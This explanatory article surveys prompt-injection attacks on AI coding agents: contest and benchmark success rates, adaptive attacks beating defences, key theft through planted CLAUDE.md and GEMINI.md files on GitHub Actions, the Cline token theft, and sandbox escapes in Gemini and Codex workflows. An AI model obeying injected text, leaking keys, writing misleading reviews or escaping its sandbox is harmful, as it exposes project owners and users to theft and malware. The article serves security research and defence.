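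Forged error reports would probably succeed less often in current products, partly because a rules file is supposed to give the agent instructions, whereas an error report is supposed to give it information. The researchers also used editor versions from mid-2025 and let them run commands without asking. They counted a success if the editor ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if it didn't finish the job. When they checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the successes had completed the whole action, so the loose definition inflated the rates only slightly.

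### A public competition

A far larger set of attempts comes from a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, and attackers planted text in places like code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes.

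Only 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The rate was 2.51% in the coding scenarios and 4.82% in those where agents used other tools, such as email or shopping services. Across models, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are far below those from VATS and *Your AI, My Shell*, partly because of what the organisers counted.

The official success rates are based on every try, including early experiments that participants didn't think worth submitting. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted for judging, 12.8% succeeded. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid it in about 24% of its cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of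 attempts, four times its official rate. For key theft, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant, because once an agent has sent a key to an attacker, mentioning it afterwards doesn't help much.

In other ways the contest was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to the point where the agent encountered their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though a real attacker could get more than one turn.

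Results also varied widely between scenarios. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. When the researchers tried 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 against the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. One attack template, which presented the agent's task as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

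Forged reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, at 4.3%, which fits the findings of Ye and colleagues. But most of the models ran with reasoning mode off, and the organisers couldn't say whether the strategy would work as well with it on. They later tested only Kimi K2 both ways, and turning reasoning on reduced the success rate of reused attacks from 35% to 30%.

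### Training a model to resist

The competition suggests that a more capable model isn't automatically safer, and that much probably depends on how its developer trained it. Attackers succeeded clearly less often against the Claude and GPT families than against the others. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for example, had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

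Developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* summarises the results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. In a general Gray Swan test, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model controlled a web browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

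A low attack success rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. VentureBeat compared two results for the earlier Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The restricted coding environment is closer to a coding agent's normal work, but many agents can also browse the web and use outside services.

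About a month after the release of Opus 5, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack on Claude Code by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger reports that it works 80% of the time against Opus 5 in the largely unsupervised auto mode. This is consistent with the system card, because a benchmark measures how a model handles a particular set of attacks, while Rehberger could look for one that the model and its safeguards handled badly.

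### Defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested that difference on 12 published defences. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, usually in tests against a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated attack. The researchers instead designed attacks that could adapt to each defence. In one method, a language model proposed changes to the attack text, a program scored the results, and the next round built on the best versions. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

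Some of the defences rely on the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. The VATS error messages use the same pretext. Reminding the model of the user's request doesn't help, because the model treats the harmful action as part of that request.

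This makes Tenet's report that warnings failed more believable. Warnings can still help, since they blocked nearly all the fixed attacks and an attacker who sends one crude message may never try another. The repository instructions in Gemini CLI and Codex may have helped in the same way against the VATS texts, which the researchers developed on bare models and not on those products.

Training on known attacks had a similar weakness. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in tool output, but adaptive ones succeeded 96% of the time. A version of the model was also tested in the public competition, where the Claude and GPT models did better. Participants could revise their text after seeing a model's response, so Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate isn't just the result of testing on old attacks. Training can make successful attacks much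 harder to find, but it hasn't eliminated them.

Detectors are separate models that screen text for injections before or after the main model handles it. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and the adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Injected error reports would be even harder to screen out, because genuine ones often contain commands. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

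A more elaborate defence called MELON runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the tools' output rather than the user. Adaptive attacks beat MELON 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how it worked. The rate rose to 95% when they did, because they could then instruct the model to behave differently when summarising.

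These tests gave attackers more than they would usually have, with no meaningful limit on computing power and access to the detectors' confidence scores. Someone who sends a forged report to a stranger's Sentry project gets no such feedback and may not learn that an attempt failed. But that attacker can install the same coding agent, practise on it and send only the version that works. The study measured whether each defence could be beaten, not how much time or money that took. A defence that takes a lot of time or money to beat would still reduce the number of attackers.

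In a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

### How repeated attempts add up

Forged error reports cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can tolerate a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of the results of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

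The Decoder reported a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once about 38% of the time with ten attempts and more than 99% of the time with 100.

The formula overestimates the risk here because some scenarios are much harder than others, and repeating an attack doesn't help much where the model reliably recognises it. If 9.4% of attempts succeeded in half the scenarios and none succeeded in the other half, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, but the chance of at least one success would be about 31% after ten attempts and could never pass 50%. The real benchmark was less extreme, but the same effect would explain why its results rose more slowly than the formula predicts.

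Attacks on older models succeeded much faster. Against most models in the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks succeeded in 20–60% of the test scenarios with one query and in nearly all of them with ten.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers can learn from failed attempts and reuse texts that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who already has such a text therefore has a chance of success closer to 50% than to the 0.5% average for Opus 4.5.

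If 1,000 companies use the same agent with the same settings, a text sent to all of them will tend to work on many or on almost none, so the results can't be treated as 1,000 independent attempts. An average success rate of 1% could mean about ten hijacked agents every time, or hundreds on the rare occasion that an attacker finds the right wording. A company would learn more about its own risk by testing the strongest known attacks on its own agent, with the permissions its developers use.

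## Tests of key theft on live build pipelines

Simulations leave out some of what determines whether an agent on a build server can leak a key, such as where the server stores its keys and what its sandbox blocks. *GitInject*, published in June 2026 and revised in November, therefore ran its attacks on GitHub Actions, GitHub's real build service. Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attacks on Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and the open-source agent Cline. On most of the models they tested, a stranger's request for a key failed in the description of a proposed change but worked in a configuration file.

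### Agents with nobody watching

A developer who uses an agent interactively starts the session, chooses the folder and can refuse a command. Anthropic advises users who handle untrusted content to review suggested commands before approving them. But on a build server, a stranger can start the session by opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or writing in an issue. In the set-ups Isbarov and colleagues tested, nobody read the agent's commands.

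Some harnesses also made fewer checks when they ran unattended. Google's Gemini CLI required a person to mark a folder as trusted before it loaded the folder's settings, but on a build server it trusted the folder automatically. A stranger's settings file could therefore run code on the server, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The program also ignored detailed limits on which commands the agent could run when it was in a mode that skips approval prompts. Google fixed both problems in April 2026.

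Having a developer present doesn't always prevent an attack. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes flaws in Claude Code that let a malicious repository's settings run commands before the prompt to trust the folder appeared. Another flaw sent the developer's login token to an attacker's address before any notice appeared. Anthropic has patched these flaws.

### What a stranger's pull request can reach

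A build server is usually a temporary virtual machine. Besides the GITHUB_TOKEN, cloud keys and publishing tokens, it may hold API keys for outside services (Microsoft, 2026). An agent needs one of these keys for its model provider. Before agents, a workflow followed only the steps that the project's maintainers had written, but an agent chooses its own steps.

The event that starts a workflow determines which keys its jobs get. Under the pull_request trigger, a job started from a fork (a stranger's copy of the repository) gets a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and no other secrets, according to GitHub. Under pull_request_target, the job gets the project's token and secrets. A project that wants an agent to review strangers' changes automatically has a reason to choose pull_request_target, because the agent can't call its model without the provider's key.

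Isbarov and colleagues switched the Gemini workflow to pull_request_target for this reason, which Google documents with a security warning. They left the Claude and Codex workflows on pull_request and argue that an agent can leak the GITHUB_TOKEN even there. But under GitHub's rules, a job from a stranger's fork would have no provider key, so it couldn't run the model, and its read-only token couldn't post the stolen text as a comment. A read-only token for a public repository would also be of little use to a thief. The Claude and Codex results therefore seem to apply mainly to projects that give such jobs extra privileges, or to attackers who can add a branch to the project itself.

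Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, scanned 13,392 real workflows that use AI tools. In 881 of them, text that an outsider could write reached a model and could affect what happened next. An effective check on who could trigger the workflow protected 362 of these. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows scanned.

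Only 103 of the 496 let an outsider steer the agent's own actions. In most of the others, the risk came from a fixed script that used the model's output. "Exploitable" means only that a path existed, whether or not a model would obey. The text came from an issue's title or body in 86.5% of cases, but attacks through issues worked in only one of GitInject's six combinations of attack and workflow. Wang and colleagues counted only text in issues, pull requests, comments and code-change records, so their total excludes exposure through configuration files.

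### Why a configuration file carries more authority

The description of a pull request reaches the model as part of the user's request, and many models have learned to distrust instructions there. A configuration file from the same stranger takes another route:

1. The stranger adds a file called CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md to the pull request. Projects normally use these files to explain their conventions to an agent.
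2. The workflow downloads the project as it would look with the stranger's changes merged, a step called checkout. The file lands in the agent's working folder.
3. The harness finds the file and loads it before the agent reads the pull request. Anthropic's action tells the model to "always read and follow" it.
4. The agent reviews the change while following instructions that appear to come from the operator, the person who set it up.

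The researchers compared the two routes by trying to steal Gemini's API key. The Gemini harness removes this key from the environment of the commands it runs, but the key remains in the harness's own process. An instruction in the pull request's description to recover the key from that process failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models, while the same instruction in GEMINI.md succeeded in all five runs on each. Attempts to steal the GITHUB_TOKEN from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 also failed by the first route and succeeded by the second.

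The wording of the attacks doesn't explain the difference. The researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of the token theft and ten of an attack on the agent's judgment, then tried each by both routes on Sonnet 4.5. All 20 succeeded when placed in the configuration file and failed when placed in the description.

Five runs without a success are too few to call a model safe. After *n* such runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an estimated proportion, is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). For five runs this is 43%, so an attack that failed every time could still have a success rate that high. An attack that worked 2.5% of the time, the average for coding scenarios in the Gray Swan competition, would fail in all five runs about 88% of the time.

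The evidence that the routes differ is stronger than the evidence for either route's success rate. If the route made no difference, all five successes in the ten runs would come from the configuration-file route only once in 252 times.

Failed attacks in one test don't show that a key is safe. GitInject never got a key from Claude through the text of a pull request or issue. But Microsoft obtained the Anthropic API key in a laboratory copy of a Claude workflow that outsiders could trigger, using a prompt that it considered typical of what could arrive through an issue or comment. The prompt presented the task as a compliance review and had the agent alter the key so that neither the model nor GitHub's secret scanner recognised it. Microsoft doesn't report how many attempts this took. The harness ran shell commands in a sandbox without the key, but its file-reading tool worked outside that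 sandbox. Anthropic blocked access to the files concerned within a week of Microsoft's report.

### Results by model

Isbarov and colleagues tested 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 worked on at least one model. Ten of the 23 tried to steal keys, and five of those worked. Four used configuration files, and the fifth used a pull request description to steal the GITHUB_TOKEN from Codex running GPT-4o mini, a small and much older model.

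The table counts the attacks that succeeded on each model, including attacks on an agent's judgment. It leaves out the Cline tests and an attack that only runs up the victim's bill.

| Model | Through pull request or issue text | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
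| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their developers, resisted every attack in the table. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, obeyed both configuration files. Because each model faced only two such attacks, the researchers don't claim a trend, and they can't tell whether capability, training or the system prompt made the difference. All nine models predate Claude Opus 5.

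*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) points out that Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration. A model can therefore resist malicious instructions in the file by ignoring them. But developers write the file because they want the agent to follow it, and a model that ignored unusual instructions there would also ignore some legitimate ones.

A project can also include a settings file that lists MCP servers for the harness to start. Anthropic's GitHub action used to read this file from a stranger's pull request and start every server on the list. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) warned that this could run the stranger's code and expose the workflow's secrets. Opus 4.7's better resistance wouldn't have helped, because the harness started the servers without involving the model.

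The attack on an agent's judgment does not steal a key, but it could help an attacker get malicious code into a project. The researchers opened a pull request proposing a security module with a flaw that lets an attacker work out a secret from small differences in response time. Claude found the flaw in a normal review. When the researchers added a CLAUDE.md file to the pull request with a note that another team reviewed such code, Claude reported only unrelated problems and described the flawed part as properly handled.

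Cline, running GPT-4o mini, leaked information without any configuration file. Anyone could start it by mentioning it in a comment, and a request disguised as a routine diagnosis made it publicly list the owner's private repositories. The attack that runs up the victim's bill worked on all four agents, including Claude with Opus 4.7. It used a very long pull request to trigger a very long reply, which cost the owner $1.11 each time. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions does little against this attack, because it makes the agent do more of its normal work.

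### GitLab and Hugging Face

The researchers also tried two of the attacks on GitLab, a code host, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, using Claude Code in workflows they had written themselves. The configuration-file attack worked on GitLab as it had on GitHub. In one case, the result on Hugging Face differed from the result shared by GitHub and GitLab, which the researchers cite as a reason not to generalise to other build services. They didn't test GitLab's own agent, Duo, so the replication shows that the weakness isn't limited to GitHub but doesn't show how common it is elsewhere.

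### Why simulations missed real attacks

To see whether simulations would have found the same weaknesses, Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt ten attack tasks in three simulated benchmarks: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They combined these tasks with five models and two jobs for the agent. Of the 69 combinations that fit all three simulators, 14 succeeded on the real service. The simulators missed most or all of those 14.

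Tests on a simulated command line can miss key theft, mainly because there is no real build server behind it. GitHub's checkout step, for instance, can leave the GITHUB_TOKEN in a file on disk. An agent that obeys an instruction to read the file gets the token on a real server, but the simulator returns an empty reply and records a failed attack, even though the agent made the same mistake.

Some attacks also succeeded in simulation but would fail on the real server, where the sandbox hides the token from the agent's commands or blocks the connection needed to send it out. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested planting instructions in the error message of a failing test, so that an agent sent to repair the test would attach a project's release label to unreviewed code. This worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account, but from an outsider's fork the workflow never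 started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks first.

The size of the gap is weak evidence about simulators in general. The researchers chose six of the ten tasks because those tasks depended on details of a live server, and they note that AgentDojo was never meant to reproduce one. The June version reported 80 real successes in 100 combinations, of which AgentDojo missed 57. Dropping 31 combinations from that set would leave at least 49 successes, not the revision's 14, so the revision must also have changed some of the live results. The example of the stored token is good evidence that AgentDojo misses some real attacks, but the percentages are less reliable.

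### What each defence stops and costs

The researchers tested defences on nine attacks, leaving out the two that came through issues, and on five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or a gap in the tests. The ordinary tasks matter because a defence could block every attack by stopping the agent from doing anything. The table summarises what they expect each measure to stop and what drawbacks it has.

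| Defence | Attacks stopped | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Not storing the token on disk | Theft of the stored GITHUB_TOKEN through a pull request's description | None |
| Removing shell tools | Key thefts that need shell commands, including those through configuration files | A lot, if the agent needs a shell for its work |
| Stripping configuration files | Key theft and misleading reviews through those files | Review of genuine changes to documentation and agent instructions |
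| Filtering authors | All attacks from people outside the project | Automatic review of outside contributions |
| Not storing the token and removing shell tools | The key thefts in the first two rows, but not misleading reviews | The same as removing shell tools |

One added line in the workflow stops it from storing the token, and the researchers recommend this setting for every project, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect the model provider's key and may not remove every copy of the token. The Gemini workflow already used the setting, yet the GEMINI.md attack recovered a GITHUB_TOKEN from the server's temporary folder. GitHub's *Checkout v7* explains that version 6 of the checkout step moved the token to a separate file, but the CLAUDE.md attack still stole the token from the Claude workflow, which used that version.

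Removing tools blocks more attacks, but it is easy to leave too much in place. The Gemini agent could run only five commands for reading and printing text, and those were enough to steal a key. The Claude workflow allowed only a few commands for viewing and commenting on pull requests, and a tool for inline comments. Microsoft obtained a key in its test through a file-reading tool, which a project might keep after removing the shell because a reviewer has to read files. Restricting commands also can't prevent a misleading review, since the agent only has to write a comment.

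Stripping configuration files targets the route behind most of GitInject's key thefts and covers six of the nine attacks. It is hard to know which files to strip, because during the study agents began accepting more formats from a repository, including custom commands and tools written in ordinary programming languages. A filter that removes only Markdown files would miss these, though the researchers didn't test them as routes for injection.

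Anthropic chose a lighter version of this defence for its settings files. Since version 1.0.74, its GitHub action has replaced the stranger's copies with those from the project's own branch before the agent starts, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*. A stranger's edits therefore have no effect until a maintainer accepts them. The same approach would suit instruction files, but it would still need a complete list of them.

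Filtering by author is the most reliable measure in the table, but it works by blocking requests from outsiders. An open-source project that installed an agent to help with strangers' contributions would lose most of the agent's benefit. Wang and colleagues found that few tools make filtering easy, since only 21 of the 1,033 AI actions they examined offered an explicit check on who was calling them.

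The researchers recommend that any project accepting outside contributions at least avoid storing the token and remove shell tools. Stripping configuration files as well would stop the misleading reviews that come through those files, but not those that come through a pull request's description, which worked on GPT-4o mini and both Gemini Flash models. To stop those, a project would have to filter authors or have a person check changes that the agent approves.

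GitHub has since made one of the tested set-ups harder to attack. GitHub (2026) announced on 18 June that its checkout step would by default block downloads of a fork's code under pull_request_target, the trigger used in the Gemini tests. The security company Socket reported that GitHub would extend the change to older supported versions in July, but projects pinned to an exact version wouldn't receive it automatically. The change doesn't cover workflows that download a stranger's code in other ways, or that start when someone comments on an issue.

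A project can also require a maintainer to approve each run from a fork, as GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* describes, so that no agent starts and no key is exposed without approval. Isbarov and colleagues reported no success rate for this measure, because once approved, the agent runs as it did in their tests. The protection therefore depends on the maintainer noticing a malicious instruction file in the proposed changes before approving the agent's review of them.

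## Reported flaws and actual thefts

Most published accounts of hijacked coding agents describe flaws that researchers demonstrated with test keys or in their own repositories, so nobody lost anything. An exception is the February 2026 incident involving Cline, an open-source coding agent, which had victims. Someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, and probably got the token through an AI agent that read issues filed by strangers.

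### The Cline incident

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, to sort and answer new issues on the project's GitHub page. They used Anthropic's GitHub action, which normally works only for people who can already change the repository. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the maintainers had opened it to every GitHub user and let the agent run shell commands. Anyone could therefore open an issue that an agent with shell access would read.

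The agent had few keys of its own. Its GITHUB_TOKEN could write to issues but couldn't change the code, and the only other secret within direct reach was the API key for the model. The tokens for publishing Cline belonged to a separate workflow that built a test release every night. But the two workflows shared a cache, a store of downloaded packages that saves build servers from fetching them again. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how an attacker could use it to get from one workflow to the other:

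1. The attacker opens an issue whose title persuades Claude to install a package, which runs the attacker's code on the build server.
2. That code fills the cache with junk. GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, so the genuine packages disappear.
3. The code saves altered packages under the names that the nightly workflow expects.
4. The nightly workflow loads them and runs the attacker's code, which can then read the publishing tokens.

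Until November 2025, GitHub cleared excess entries only once a day, which made the second step much harder. The nightly tokens could also publish Cline's main releases, because two of the stores that distribute Cline tie a token to the publisher rather than to one product, and on npm the nightly and main releases were the same package.

Khan tried the first step in a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. In their tests, Isbarov and colleagues never got a key from Claude through an issue, but Khan's text asked the agent to install a package, not to reveal a key. Installing packages is normal in software work, and this package's setup script ran before Claude could inspect it. A model that has learned to refuse requests for secrets may still agree to install a package.

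### The token that Cline failed to revoke

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks and received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed its AI triage workflows within 30 minutes. The same day, it stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing tokens and began replacing the tokens.

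Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension stores correctly, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. It had checked the result on npm's page of tokens for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline tokens for npm and OpenVSX, one of the extension stores. Khan passed the warning on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. But the npm token still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

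The only change in the new version was a script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. The Hacker News (2026) notes that everyone who installed version 2.3.0 in those hours was affected, while people who used Cline as a code editor extension were not. Cline reports that nobody accessed users' data and describes the impact as low. That is a fair description of the harm, but the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to the same people.

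After the unauthorised release, Cline replaced its stored npm token with temporary authorisation for each build. Cline now has to test that the old key no longer works whenever it replaces one.

### Established and inferred steps

Nobody has published a complete record of the theft. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) investigated it with the help of an AI tool and recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January with instructions planted in its title, then closed it about five minutes later and renamed it "user error".

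| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could get the agent to run commands | Cline's account and Khan's tests on a copy | Established |
| A stranger planted instructions in a real Cline issue | The recovered issue | Established |
| Claude obeyed them | Khan's success with similar text on a copy | Inferred |
| Someone tampered with the cache | Unusual failures in the nightly workflow from 31 January to 3 February | Inferred, with good evidence |
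| The npm token left through the nightly workflow | The signs of tampering, and the workflow's access to the token | Inferred |
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with the token that Cline had failed to revoke | Cline's account | Established |
| The author of the issue also published the release | Timing and method only | Inferred |

Khan considers the issue triage workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done with the workflow but does not say that the thief did it.

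The planted title closely resembled tests Khan had run in early January in a public copy of the repository. Anyone watching Khan's GitHub activity could therefore have read the method while Cline left the private report unanswered. Bargury concludes that the unknown account found the method this way.

Bargury also has "high confidence" that the person behind the account stole the token and published the release. This seems too strong, because the account and the code it used are gone, and nothing public connects either to the token. Someone else could have read Khan's tests too. Bargury's view that the intruder was a bug hunter rather than a criminal has better support. The account had just been probing a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and the release did little harm.

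### Keys posted back to GitHub

Cline could have known that its setting was dangerous. In early December 2025, about two weeks before Cline added its workflow, Daelman of the security company Aikido warned in *PromptPwnd* that an attacker could almost always get a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN from projects that let any GitHub user start Anthropic's action.

PromptPwnd's main demonstration was an attack on the workflow that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could edit issues and pull requests. It could use only four commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. Daelman's planted issue still got the agent to write the keys into the issue's own text, where anyone could have read them on a public project.

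Daelman used test keys in a private copy of the repository, so no real key left Google. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido's claim that the flaw affects at least five Fortune 500 companies is harder to assess, because Aikido doesn't name them. Daelman also writes that only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable, and that some attacks would require a collaborator's permissions.

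*Takedown* (2025), an earlier study of coding agents, also demonstrated a key theft that began with an issue. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University extended the idea to agents from three companies and called it Comment and Control. The table gives the results reported in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

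| Agent | Where the planted text was | What the agent gave up | The company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Credentials, in a review finding or the log | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one tool, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | A full API key | Added warnings to the system prompt, paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Credentials found on the build server | Called it a known architectural limitation, paid $500 |

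All three companies confirmed the findings. The first two attacks required no action from the victim, but the Copilot attack required a person to assign the issue to Copilot. That person would have been unlikely to notice the attack, because GitHub doesn't display the kind of comment that contained the instructions.

Guan objected that Google's and Anthropic's fixes left the agents with nearly the same tools as before. Guan expects the attack on Claude to work again with different text but didn't try to fully bypass the fix.

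*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the same team, gives a reason to take the prediction seriously. The team built a program that studies a workflow, writes a planted text for it and rewrites the text after each failure. One of the program's targets was the Gemini action, whose prompt labelled strangers' text as untrusted. The action also limited the agent to a short list of commands and, as in GitInject's tests, kept the key out of the environment where those commands ran. The program still stole the key, because the agent's own process held a copy.

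Isbarov and colleagues had failed to get the key from there through a pull request's description. Fendley and colleagues succeeded against one of the same models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, after an average of six rounds. They used an issue comment instead of a pull request, but it probably mattered more that their program adapted its text, while Isbarov and colleagues used a fixed one. Across nine combinations of workflow and model, the program needed an average of between two and six rounds to reach its goal. Two general-purpose attack methods never succeeded in the workflows that restricted the agent's commands.

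### A private file in a public comment

A hijacked agent can also leak private text other than keys. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* described an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that lets teams write instructions for a build-server agent in ordinary language. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

The workflow in the demonstration started when an issue was assigned. It could post public comments and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. After an automated rule assigned the issue, the agent copied the README file (a project's introductory page) from a private repository into a public comment.

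Both repositories appear to have been Noma's own, so no outsider lost anything. Levi published the issue and the record of the run, so others can check the result. Levi got past GitHub's safeguards against this kind of leak by trying different wordings until one worked. The file contained no key, but an agent that can read a private repository can also read any key left in it.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub hadn't documented it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) called the workflow misconfigured. Both descriptions can be true because an organisation can prevent the leak by not giving an agent that reads strangers' issues access to private repositories, but if the agent has that access, GitHub's safeguards can fail. The demonstration therefore applies only to organisations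 that have chosen to set up an agent this way.

### An error in a clean repository

The attacks so far began with text on GitHub's website and ended on a build server. Mozilla's 0DIN, which studies security flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack that begins when a developer asks Claude Code to set up a project. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes the project's repository as clean, so a search for malicious code would probably find nothing. An error during setup misled the agent, creating the risk of a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the developer's computer.

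The developer's keys were at risk because such a connection gives an attacker the same access as the developer, but eWeek doesn't report that 0DIN took any. The case fits Patel and Pai's idea that agents treat error messages as guidance. But one demonstration can't show whether the error format mattered, since the agent might have followed the same instruction in a setup guide.

### The Codex workflow

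Nine months after the Cline release, researchers reported a similar weakness in OpenAI's Codex project. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an attack that again started with an agent that labelled new issues and ended with the project's npm package. Worty and Madder work for Depi, a company that sells tools for finding such weaknesses. They say the flaw gave them control over the publishing pipeline of the real package, which developers download millions of times a month.

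*Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* ("Codex's sandbox failed to hold an AI agent"; Antipov, 2026) gives a narrower account of what the researchers proved. As with Cline, the workflow accepted issues from any user and put their text straight into the prompt. In Depi's own test environment, a planted issue got Codex to run commands. These commands could read two GitHub tokens from memory through a local channel that the sandbox left open to outside processes. The researchers planned to use the tokens to tamper with the cache and then reach the publishing workflow.

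Several things separate this from control of the real package:

- Depi had tested the escape with a sandbox setting that let the agent write to the project's files, while OpenAI's public workflow only let it read them.
- In June 2026, GitHub had restricted the ability of workflows started by untrusted events to write to the cache, so the next step depended on the workflow's exact permissions.
- The last stage required a maintainer to delete a fake release.
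- Depi didn't publish an altered version of Codex, and Antipov found no evidence that anyone else had.

The demonstration shows that an agent may still be able to get keys that are kept out of the environment where its commands run, as Fendley and colleagues also found with Gemini. In response to the report, OpenAI replaced the agent with a call to a model that can't run commands. It paid an initial $1,000 and was still deciding on the final amount in mid-November.

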